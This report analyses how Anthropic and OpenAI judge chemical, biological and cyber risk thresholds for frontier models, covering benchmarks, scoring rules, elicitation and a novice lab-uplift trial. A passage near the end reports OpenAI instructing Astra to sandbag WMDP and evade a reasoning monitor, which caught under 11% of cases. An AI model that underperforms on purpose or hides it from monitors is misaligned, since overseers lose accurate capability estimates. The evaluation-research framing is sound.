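Anthropic gave its first verdict on a Mythos model, Mythos Preview, in April 2026, under the old wording. According to *Section 1* of an online summary of the model's system card, Anthropic considered the risk of catastrophe from novel weapons low, with substantial uncertainty. As part of the evidence, *Section 2* reports that two experts in defense against chemical weapons found the model a useful "force multiplier" but incapable of novel insights, and that the results in biology were similar.

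For Mythos 5, Anthropic called the verdict "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and placed the model near the threshold. It listed the evidence on both sides in detail that few developers have matched. The strongest evidence that the model had crossed it was a planning exercise in which teams of generalist biologists outperformed specialists overall. Experts who tested the model also called it the strongest they had evaluated, and several said it did work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant.

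The third piece of evidence came from a test of AAV packaging. Most earlier models did worse when Anthropic gave them training data that might mislead them, and Anthropic had taken this as a sign of poor judgment. Mythos 5 did not do worse, so Anthropic counted the result as evidence that the model might have crossed the threshold, even though this went against its own verdict.

Anthropic judged that two weaknesses outweighed this evidence. The model rarely came up with ideas that reviewers considered new, and its strategic judgment was poor. For example, it carried out plans even after noticing flaws in them. These weaknesses are relevant to the threshold because a world-leading specialist would presumably do better in both areas.

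Anthropic's other reasons are harder to accept, because they would apply to almost any result. It wrote that it gave less weight to impressive scores because AI models tend to do worse in real work than on well-defined tests. That is a fair lesson from software engineering, where Anthropic has the most experience. But Anthropic did not say how much less weight it gave them, so the same reason could be used to dismiss any score. It also wrote that it could not check in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work, but the designs might have worked either better or worse than the reviewers expected.

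Mythos 5.1 followed in September. In the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic found modest gains over Mythos 5 and again placed the model below CB-2, with some uncertainty. It named four disqualifying weaknesses, two of which Mythos 5 had shared. The two new ones were that the model sometimes misrepresented the conclusions of published research, and that it gave unhedged estimates and made plans that ignored practical limits.

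The new faults were real, and Anthropic explained that they matter because catching them takes expertise. Still, a list of faults that grows while the model improves is reason for suspicion, because testers who look for faults in any model or person will find some. It is harder to say whether a well-resourced team would lack the expertise to catch the model's faults. Anthropic reported that users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. The CB-2 threshold concerns a team using the model, and a well-funded team could include several people who know how to challenge it. The weaknesses keep the model below the threshold only if they are in the judgment that the team's missing specialist would have supplied.

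Anthropic also suspected that the weaknesses were more pronounced in the helpful-only version its experts had used than in the model it released, and acknowledged that this modestly reduced its confidence. If so, the experts' findings would have understated the released model's abilities, which would have favored the milder verdict.

### What Anthropic might count as a crossing

Anthropic's automated tests could not have produced a verdict of CB-2. Anthropic ran the same two tests, made with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, on Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. In one, the model gets a set of RNA sequences with scores, predicts the scores of others, and designs new sequences that should score highly. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology. Anthropic set one mark at the 75th percentile of their scores and another at the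 best score. Both models passed the first mark on average, and each beat the best person in at least one of its eight attempts.

For the other test, the AAV one, Anthropic set the pass mark at ESM-2's score. Every model it tested from Claude Sonnet 4.6 onward had passed. Anthropic calls such tests "necessary but insufficient" indicators, so they are of little further use for the verdict once a model has passed.

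OpenAI's AAV test also came from Dyno, and OpenAI set its threshold at about twice the ESM-2 score. The two companies' tasks and scoring methods differ, so their numbers are not directly comparable. But both companies reached the same mild verdict, even though Astra scored below OpenAI's threshold and the Mythos models passed Anthropic's. OpenAI based its verdict on the score, while Anthropic had to justify its verdict on other grounds.

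It found them in expert judgment. For Mythos 5.1, experts rated how much the model had helped them on a scale from 0 to 4. A 4 means the model provided rare and crucial insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert, which is close to the wording of CB-2. The biologists' median rating was 2, and no expert has yet given any Claude model a 4. This scale is the closest thing to a stated test of the threshold, and Anthropic could make it one by saying how many experts would have to give a 4, and for which parts of the work, before it changed its verdict.

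The number of experts would then matter a great deal. Only three chemists rated Mythos 5.1. Two gave it a 3, which means it was on a level with a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. The average is 2, but it would have been 3 if the third chemist had agreed with the others.

Outside reviewers who examined the published evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed with Anthropic that it probably falls short of CB-2. Their objections were to the way Anthropic had reached the verdict:

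- It depended on the subjective ratings of what may have been fewer than ten experts.
- Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological risks, although it had given a version of the model to outside testers for other risks.
- The model may have had too small a budget on the RNA task. The reviewers estimated that the human participants had between two and ten times the resources.

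The reviewers suggested that, at a minimum, an outside assessor should see all the unpublished data and publish its own conclusion. Their agreement with the verdict is some evidence for it, since they had no stake in defending it. But they worked from evidence that Anthropic had selected and summarized, so they could check its reasoning but not its observations.

Anthropic announced its next model on November 9, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). (Fable is the same model as Mythos with stricter safeguards.) Anthropic again judged the model to be below CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who reviews most major system cards, quotes the system card's findings that no plan in Anthropic's expert exercise scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility and that the model still misjudged how new its ideas were. He agreed with the verdict but asked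 for "clarity on what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold".

Anthropic could easily use the feasibility score to define a threshold. If a 3 is reassuring, some higher score would not be, and Anthropic could name that score before it tests the next model. Without such a number, the verdict can stay the same as long as each model is only a little better than the last. Mowshowitz doubted that this method would catch a sudden change in advance, though the chance that this particular step had crossed the threshold seemed small.

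Another proposal is to add warning levels between the existing thresholds. The post *do ai biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* starts from the fact that Anthropic added protections to Mythos 5 without finding that it had crossed CB-2. It recommends keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and basing the levels between them on how far a model reduces particular bottlenecks. Developers would then have to define partial progress in advance, which is easier than defining when a model replaces a specialist.

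### The cybersecurity verdict

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish when given only a general goal.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached this level. On September 1, OpenAI said that Astra met the threshold. Because of this verdict, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections.

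As in biology, the first evidence came from a benchmark. Astra scored 100% on a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into attacks. OpenAI suspected that the score was too high because Astra might have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and succeeded by recalling a different one. A developer that wanted to discount the score could have cited this problem and ended its investigation.

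OpenAI built a harder test instead, using flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than its predecessor, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's experts then tested it on a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to give the model ideas. Astra found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks, in 12 hours for the operating system and 29 hours for the browser. OpenAI withheld the products' names and reported the flaws to their maintainers.

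The experts later found that the browser version lacked some of the protections in the one the public uses. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Biology tests also differ from real-world conditions, but here OpenAI could resolve the difference in half a day.

OpenAI still had to use some judgment. Its definition calls for attacks on "many" well-protected systems, and its own experts described two. In independent tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of Astra's successes used previously unknown flaws. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have cited these failures as evidence that Astra had not crossed the threshold, but it gave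 more weight to the model's successes.

### Why the score and the verdict agreed

The cybersecurity threshold is about what the model can do alone, so OpenAI did not have to recruit novices, pick a year for comparison or decide how much help counts as meaningful. The test can also use the same software that people run at home, whereas AAV is not a dangerous virus. Success is easy to recognize because the attack either works or doesn't. The argument that a score is only a proxy for real-world help therefore hardly applies, which leaves little room to accept the score and deny the danger.

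Biologists cannot copy this method directly. The equivalent test would be to make a new pathogen that a model had designed and see whether it spread, which would create the danger that the threshold exists to prevent. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have a good excuse for relying on indirect evidence about novel weapons, but less of an excuse for not saying how they would interpret it. Anthropic can say, for example, whether a plan with a feasibility score of 6 out of 10 would change its verdict, without anyone having to make the pathogen.

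A developer could also test more than a written prediction without making a real weapon. One part of OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology is whether the model can do the whole job without human involvement, which depends on the model alone, much like the threshold in cybersecurity. A developer could test this with a harmless organism in an automated laboratory, where the model would have to design, build and check something that works. The organism would still be a substitute for the real pathogen, but the test would include the physical steps, which none of the four Critical tests does.

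## The defense that written tests overstate practical ability

A model may answer questions about laboratory work very well and still be unable to help a beginner carry it out. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) states this defense most plainly, claiming that making a biological weapon takes hands-on skills that the models cannot replace. In 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra as High in biology but still left room for the argument, adding that laboratory studies with people "may ultimately change this conclusion". Outside researchers have done more than developers to work out in detail what the written tests miss.

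The defense holds only if the tests leave out something an attacker needs and models are much less useful for that part than for the part the tests cover. The omissions are easy to find, but showing the difference in usefulness takes evidence from outside the tests, because a high score doesn't settle whether a model can help with what they leave out.

### What a written test leaves out

A multiple-choice question contains the right answer, so the model only has to recognize it, whereas someone whose experiment has failed has no list to choose from. When OpenAI removed the options from ProtocolQA, the test about faulty laboratory protocols, both o1-preview and a new group of experts scored far lower, so the comparison between people and models changed much less than the scores did.

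Improving the written test can easily fix this. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes the multiple-choice format of the team's earlier test, LAB-Bench, as a concession that made grading easier. The new test mostly requires open answers and uses more realistic material, such as a whole research paper instead of a single figure. Models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on it, but it also has many new questions, so the drop doesn't show how much the answer options alone had helped.

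No written test can include hand skills. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, use the term "somatic tacit knowledge" for know-how that people acquire only through physical practice. They accept that written tests miss it, but they doubt that it matters as much as the strongest skeptics think. Expert virologists do not seem to rank it far above the other obstacles. Some tacit knowledge can also be put into words, such as which step of a procedure usually goes wrong, and a model can pass that part on. Trials with people are needed to measure how quickly they pick up the rest with a model's help.

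Most test questions also cover a single problem, while real laboratory work is a long sequence of steps in which mistakes add up. Suppose a procedure has 20 steps and a model has a 95% chance of giving good advice on each. If every step has to go right and nobody notices a mistake, the chance of finishing is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Most users could therefore fail even with a model that has an excellent score. But people do notice mistakes and try again. If they correct half of them, the chance rises to 0.975²⁰, or about 60%.

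Written tests can cover the planning part of a long sequence of steps. In one set of LABBench2 tasks, the model has to design a procedure for joining pieces of DNA, including every ingredient and step, and software checks whether the design would work. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tasks in which a model writes code for a laboratory robot or designs proteins with specialized software. These tests include many steps that depend on each other, but all of them take place on a computer.

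Written tests also leave out equipment and materials. They can show whether a model gives sensible advice about setting up a laboratory, but not whether someone who followed the advice could set one up. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. This is a good reason to think that attacks are unlikely, but a weaker reason to discount a test score, because an attacker needs a laboratory with or without the model. The estimate also combines access with skills, and a model might change how many people have the skills. Ho and Berg note that many people already have access to suitable facilities. For a science student with access to a university laboratory, knowledge may be the larger obstacle.

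The people who write test questions already know what matters. They name the procedure, describe what went wrong and leave out irrelevant details. A beginner may not notice that anything has gone wrong, or may describe the wrong symptom. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, object that existing tests ignore such differences between users. A small group of extremists would need much more basic help than a government program, and would ask for it differently. Test writers could use vague or mistaken questions from real beginners, but a written test still could not show what the beginners would do with the answers.

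### How the main tests work

Ho and Berg found that developers most often used three publicly described tests of biological risk: WMDP, parts of LAB-Bench, and the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI has since added its own test, TroubleshootingBench.

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of four-option multiple-choice questions, including 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) explain in *The WMDP Benchmark* that they did not want to publish a guide to making weapons, so they wrote questions about knowledge that precedes the dangerous knowledge, is close to it or forms one component of it. At least two experts from different organizations checked every question. The test was also meant to help researchers develop ways of removing hazardous knowledge from a model.

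Li and colleagues wrote that a model with a low score on their test probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into the steps that a weapon requires. They also wrote that the questions about building a biological agent mostly cover material that a low-skilled person can readily find online. A high score on those questions is therefore weak evidence of uplift.

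LAB-Bench tests whether a model can assist with ordinary biological research. Developers cite its ProtocolQA section most in arguments about laboratory skill. The section consists of published protocols with errors introduced, which the model has to find a way to fix. In *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a critique of the tests of o1-preview, Righetti rates ProtocolQA as plausibly harder than many textbook exams but at the easier end of real laboratory skill. Ho and Berg doubt that errors introduced for a test resemble the ones people make, and point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. ProtocolQA is therefore better for detecting a lack of basic skill than for showing that a model could guide a difficult project.

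SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, or VCT, is considerably harder. Virologists with doctorates or in doctoral programs wrote and reviewed its 322 questions. Each one describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and then lists four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Random guessing would succeed about 6% of the time with four statements and about 0.1% with ten. Thirty-six expert virologists who answered questions from their own specialties, with internet access, averaged 22.1%.

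Ho and Berg consider VCT much more informative than the other two because it concentrates on practical know-how about viruses that is hard to find online. They think a model outscoring the experts on VCT lends "special credibility" to the idea that the model could help amateurs. They remain skeptical of inferring uplift from any test of this kind, and VCT still gives the model a list of statements to judge.

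The scoring rule makes a large difference. In its o3 report, OpenAI used a single-answer version of the virology test, on which humans averaged 40% and o1 scored 59%. Astra scored 55.78% under the strict rule, so a direct comparison with o1 would suggest that OpenAI's models had become worse at virology. The choice of questions also matters. Beam's developer used only the 107 questions without images from a 279-question version, and warned in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that the result does not represent the complete test. Leaving out the images removes some of the practical content, because people working in a laboratory have to interpret what they see.

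TroubleshootingBench comes closest to real laboratory experience. OpenAI had PhD scientists write down 52 protocols they had used themselves. Those who had adapted a protocol from a publication had to change several steps significantly, so that a model could not find the answer online. For each protocol, the scientists wrote three questions, each of which introduced a realistic mistake and described the failed result. The model has to identify and correct the mistake in its own words. Twelve other experts took the test to provide a baseline.

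A high score on TroubleshootingBench is good evidence that a model can diagnose a failed experiment from a clear written description, but it doesn't show that a beginner could write that description or carry out the correction. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) groups the test with ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench because in all three the model looks for a mistake in a protocol. OpenAI's four tests for High biological capability all involve troubleshooting in some form, so passing three of them is weaker evidence than passing three unrelated tests.

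### Astra's scores on the four High tests

Astra passed three of the four. The refusal-adjusted score counts each refusal as a correct answer. OpenAI also adjusts for "safe completions", replies that deliberately leave out part of the answer.

| Test | Raw score | Refusal-adjusted score | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology (VCT) | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| Open-ended ProtocolQA | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
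| Tacit knowledge | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

The adjustment changes the result only for tacit knowledge. This is the multiple-choice test that OpenAI made with Gryphon Scientific, and it has 60 questions. If no refusal earned credit in the raw score, Astra answered 38 questions correctly, refused 16 and got 6 wrong. These numbers allow three ways of scoring:

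- Counting refusals as wrong gives 38/60, or 63%.
- Counting refusals as correct gives (38 + 16)/60, or 90%.
- Leaving refusals out gives 38/44, or 86%.

OpenAI describes its adjusted score as a "conservative upper bound", since Astra would probably have got some of the refused questions wrong. But Astra would have needed to get only 10 of those 16 questions right to reach 80%, and it was right on 86% of the questions it answered. It probably had the ability to pass, though the refused questions may have been harder than the rest.

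SecureBio leaves refusals out of its scores, which treats the refused questions as typical of the whole test, whereas OpenAI treats them all as questions the model could answer. SecureBio's run of VCT gave Astra 57.8%, the highest score it had observed. OpenAI's method can overstate the model's ability, but that is the better error for a safety decision because a user who gets around the refusals will have access to whatever the model knows.

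It works less well for comparing models. In June 2026, OpenAI reported scores of 55.5% on virology, 43.5% on ProtocolQA and 48.0% on TroubleshootingBench for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's raw scores are all within about two points of these, but its adjusted score on TroubleshootingBench is 15 points higher than Sol's reported one. OpenAI attributed such increases mostly to its safety training, which made Astra refuse more often, rather than to greater ability.

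That explanation is plausible but incomplete. If Astra refused more questions than Sol and still got as many right overall, it may have done better on the questions it answered. In SecureBio's tests, Astra did slightly worse than Sol on questions about human pathogens (65.9% against 66.5%) and clearly worse on rare specialist knowledge (61.6% against 67.6%). OpenAI could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing scores from a helpful-only version of Astra on the four High tests, as it did for the tests of novel design.

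OpenAI's choice of thresholds also matters. For three of the tests, it used the 80th percentile of expert scores, a score higher than about 80% of the experts got. For tacit knowledge, it used the harder standard of expert consensus, the most common expert answer to each question. In the o3 report, OpenAI had put the 80th percentile on that test at 63%. Astra would have narrowly passed that threshold even with every refusal counted as wrong.

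Astra's one failure, on ProtocolQA, also offers limited reassurance, because Astra still did about as well as the median scientist who took the test (42%). OpenAI now describes the 54% threshold as the 80th percentile, though in the o3 report it called the same number the consensus. Under either description, a model could fall short of it and still know far more than a beginner.

The experts did worse on TroubleshootingBench than on ProtocolQA, as one would expect from a test built on unpublished protocols, but Astra did better on it, and the reason is unclear. The problems that are hard for people may differ from those that are hard for models, or the answer key for ProtocolQA may reject reasonable answers. In an open-ended test, there may be more than one good way to rescue an experiment. When Laurent and colleagues wrote the successor to ProtocolQA, they told the model to name only the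 most important error, because models otherwise tend to suggest several changes.

### Tests that developers call saturated

Critics of this defense point to its timing. Developers relied on low scores on written tests as evidence that their models were safe, but once scores were high, they began to call the same tests saturated, meaning no longer very informative.

Anthropic's use of LAB-Bench is an example. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman's 2025 review, Anthropic wrote about Claude Sonnet 3.7 that it considered the test saturated and no longer thought it "a valid rule-out evaluation". In its report on the Claude 4 models a few months later, Anthropic reported that the models were below the test's threshold without mentioning its earlier view.

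Developers are sometimes right to change how much weight they give a test. Once a model scores well on a rule-out test, the test can no longer show that the danger is absent. But the developer then has less reason to think the model is safe, and needs either a harder test or a stricter verdict. OpenAI responded with a stricter verdict for its later models, while leaving open the possibility that laboratory trials would reverse it.

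OpenAI has also used the word "saturated" unusually. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.0% on TroubleshootingBench, lower than the earlier GPT-5.5, and OpenAI thought this might be because the test was saturated. Models normally get nearly everything right on a saturated test, but Sol got more than half the answers wrong. Scores can stop rising at 48% if many of the remaining questions are faulty or have several good answers, or if two models are about equally able. OpenAI published no analysis of the wrong answers that would distinguish these explanations.

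Anthropic gave a similar reason in another area of risk. In September 2026, it tested how well a helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 could run a campaign to manipulate people, and the score fell within the range it associates with one of its thresholds. Anthropic classified the result as "inconclusive" because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people instead of real ones. The use of simulated people is a sound reason for doubt, but it should also make a low score inconclusive, unless Anthropic has grounds to think simulated people are easier to manipulate than real ones.

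As models pass the written tests, developers depend more on expert judgment. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card, says the company's tests for novel weapons have drifted toward "vibe checks". MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* also found that most of Anthropic's verdict depended on exercises run by people. The most recent automated test for novel weapons that MCNAIR knew of dated from May 2026. Expert exercises can include vague questions and long projects, which is an advantage over most written tests. But they often have no pass mark, so a developer can more easily change its standard without anyone noticing.

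### How scores can understate ability

A written test measures what a model did under particular conditions, and an attacker may have better ones. OpenAI acknowledges this by calling its results a lower bound on what a model can do. Even the refusal-adjusted score is an upper limit only with respect to refusals, because it doesn't account for better prompts, more time or additional training.

A model's score can depend heavily on how many attempts it gets. If a model solves a task on 10% of its tries, and the tries are independent, it has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten tries. A developer could honestly report either 10% or 65% for the same model.

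The larger number holds only under two conditions. First, the tries must be independent. A model that always solves one task in ten and never solves the other nine also averages 10%, but ten tries would not improve its score. Second, the user must be able to recognize the successful attempt. This is often easy in cybersecurity, where an attack either works or fails. Meta gave a similar reason for counting the best of ten attempts in its cybersecurity tests of Code World Model, while it reported average scores in biology. A beginner with ten different answers to a laboratory question may have no quick way to tell which is right. Repeated attempts are therefore a weaker objection to biology scores, though a user could still ask the model to compare its answers or choose the one it gives most often.

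Stein-Perlman's review collected examples of poor elicitation from 2025 and earlier:

- Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of a test of AI research skills. METR, an organization that tests how well models work on their own, had obtained 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic said that the two scores were not directly comparable.
- Meta gave a model some cybersecurity tests, and other researchers repeated them with better methods. On one set of tasks, the score rose from 5% to 100%.
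- Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the result was about 0.72.

Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if a model succeeded in any of ten tries, because it thought a 10% success rate could probably be raised a good deal without much effort. It later gave models only one attempt on its AI research tasks.

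None of these examples comes from biology, and they don't show that the models were dangerous. Stein-Perlman wrote that Meta's model did not have dangerous cybersecurity abilities. Meta's error was to use a score of 5% to rule out an ability it had hardly tested. Models have fewer opportunities to underperform on short-answer biology questions than on long computer tasks, where they may give up early or misuse a tool.

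The right tools still matter in biology. With web access, o3 improved by 7% on the tacit knowledge test, although o4-mini did not improve. Small details of the instructions can also affect scores. Every LAB-Bench question includes the option "Insufficient information to answer the question". *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026), a paper on a tool that supplies models with research literature, found that a model told to rely only on the retrieved text chose this option whenever the text was off topic. The model's score therefore reflected the instruction as well as its knowledge of biology.

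METR's tests of o1 show that a developer can miss much of what a model can do if it puts little time and effort into testing. METR estimated that about 70% of the failures it observed were probably spurious, for example because the model had used its tools incorrectly. When METR ran o1 with simple software, the model seemed weaker than one already available to the public. After METR adapted the software, partly by letting o1 choose among six options at each step, o1 performed about as well as people who had two hours for each task.

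Scoring rules can also exaggerate ability. METR (2026) estimated the length of tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half of the time, measured by how long they would take a person. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts to cheat as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The lower figure is better because cheating on a test is a poor guide to useful work. Readers can't tell whether a score is too high or too low unless the developer explains its scoring rule.

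A model could also do badly on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on WMDP, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions on which it had deliberately underperformed. Because OpenAI asked for this behavior, the experiment doesn't show that Astra hid its ability in the High tests. But it makes a low score from a future model less reassuring, because the developer must also show that the model had not underperformed on purpose.

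### What the scores are worth as evidence

The general problem is one of construct validity, the degree to which a test score supports claims about what the test is meant to measure. It affects the whole field. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles about language model tests, warns that weak links between tasks and the abilities they represent can lead to poorly supported claims and misdirected policy.

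Ho and Berg apply the idea to biology. They treat low scores as a good sign that a model adds little risk, but call high scores "highly ambiguous". They concluded that existing tests did not provide strong evidence that models could help amateurs make biological weapons. Developers use this kind of argument to defend milder verdicts, but Ho and Berg drew nearly the opposite practical conclusion. Because the tests left the danger unproven but could not rule it out, they thought Anthropic was largely justified in giving Claude Opus 4 stronger protections.

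The first half of their rule also needs a condition. Ackerman and colleagues imagine a model that answers only 25% of the questions about tacit knowledge correctly. If those answers formed fairly complete instructions for one task, the low average would hide a serious danger. They propose organizing tests around the tasks an attacker has to complete, including non-biological ones such as keeping the work secret. A developer could then see whether a model's correct answers combine into instructions for any one task.

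SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* defends such tests, which SecureBio builds and so has an interest in defending. It ranks four kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest: theoretical arguments, tests of models, controlled studies in real laboratories, and actual incidents. Even after an incident, though, it may be hard to prove that the attacker would have failed without AI. SecureBio accepts that a multiple-choice biology test may reveal little about whether a model can coach someone through laboratory work. It defends the tests mostly on cost. Developing one costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a large enough laboratory study costs millions and may be out of date within months.

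SecureBio agrees that low scores can help rule out danger, but only if the testers have drawn out the model's full ability. It adds that wrongly clearing a dangerous model would be far worse than wrongly restricting a safe one. This weakens the case for waiting for laboratory studies to finish before taking a high score seriously.

Peppin and colleagues are more skeptical. They argue that getting information is only an early step toward a biological attack, since the attacker must still make, test and release the agent. In 2024, they knew of no experiment that had measured how better information from a model affected these later steps. They recommended studying the whole chain rather than focusing on the information models can provide, and concluded that the evidence did not support the popular concern about AI and biological weapons.

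Their conclusion about risk has held up less well than their criticism of the methods. The studies they reviewed used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, and by 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had scored higher than every human expert on each of SecureBio's four knowledge tests. The objection that written tests cover only part of the chain still applies, but a lack of evidence about the later steps does not show that models cannot help with them. After its own manual tests, SecureBio reported that Sol gave experts meaningful help with sensitive biological tasks, although people still had to make up for its weaknesses in judgment.

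SecureBio has suggested a way to connect written tests with practical results. In a laboratory study, researchers would record what participants asked the model, where its advice failed and where it helped, then look for test questions that involve the same problems. If models that do better on those questions also help people more in the laboratory, the questions would provide a cheap estimate of real uplift for each new model. SecureBio calls such measures "correlates of uplift", by analogy with the blood tests used to estimate how well a vaccine protects people. Finding them would require large studies, and SecureBio considered only one so far, a trial with 153 novices, large enough.

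## What trials with people have found

If written tests overstate practical ability, people who use a high-scoring model in a laboratory should do only a little better than people without one. The largest published trial to test this, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), found no significant difference in how many people finished the work.

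### The trial with 153 novices

The researchers, most of them from the nonprofit Active Site, recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. About four in five were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to a group with ordinary internet access and 77 to a group that could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and answers. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board but no authority over the design.

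Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked on five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with AAV, a harmless virus used in gene therapy, as a stand-in. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions or human help, and the list of available materials included some they did not need. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which participants had used a model.

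The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing AAV. Four of the 77 people with access to AI models completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* breaks the results down by task.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
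|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes with a pipette | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing AAV (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The clearest difference was in growing cells. If the models made no difference, a gap at least this large in their favor would appear about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% limit for calling a result significant. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, which is a significant difference. People with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. But the researchers compared the groups on several tasks, which makes it more likely that at least one difference would look significant by chance.

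Hong and colleagues also split the four later tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The group with AI models was ahead at 21 of them. The steps are not independent, because someone who starts a task early is likely to be ahead at every later step. Under a statistical model that accounted for the order of the steps, the probability that the AI models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

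### What the result can and cannot exclude

In the trial, 5.2% of people with models finished, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a risk ratio of 0.79. The 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which corresponds to success rates with models of about 1.6% to 17% if the internet group's rate is taken as 6.6%. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of finishing by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

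The interval is wide because only nine people finished. If two more people with models had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.18, and the models would have looked slightly helpful. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Given the rates they saw, they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

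The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which gave a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task of this kind (interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the core sequence, the ratio was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), with a 78% probability that the AI models helped at all. Because few people finished every task, these estimates also draw on the tasks that many people completed. That is sensible if an AI model helps with all the tasks to a broadly similar degree, but the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered.

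Both analyses make a very large effect unlikely. If mid-2025 models had made novices five times as likely to finish, the trial would almost certainly have shown it. A doubling remains possible. OpenAI's High threshold requires "meaningful" help, so anyone who considers a doubling meaningful cannot cite this trial as proof that the models fell short.

### What forecasters had expected

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the main result before they knew it. The group included 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table gives the median forecasts.

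| | Internet only | With models | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would finish. At a rate of 27%, about 21 of the people with models would have succeeded, but only four did. It is less clear whether the forecasters overestimated the relative benefit of a model, because a ratio of 2.3 lies inside the trial's interval. The virologists were furthest off on the success rates, but the ratio between their two medians almost equals the 1.32 from the combined analysis, so they seem to have misjudged the novices' ability more than how much a model would help.

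Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Among the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the trial's result, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and nearly half did not change their estimate. The forecasters expected 7% of novices with models to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. When asked to imagine a repeat in which 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, they gave a median estimate of 0.7% for the outbreak risk. They therefore considered such trials relevant to the risk, but even a fivefold uplift in the laboratory led to an estimate little more than double the initial 0.3%.

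### Where the novices failed

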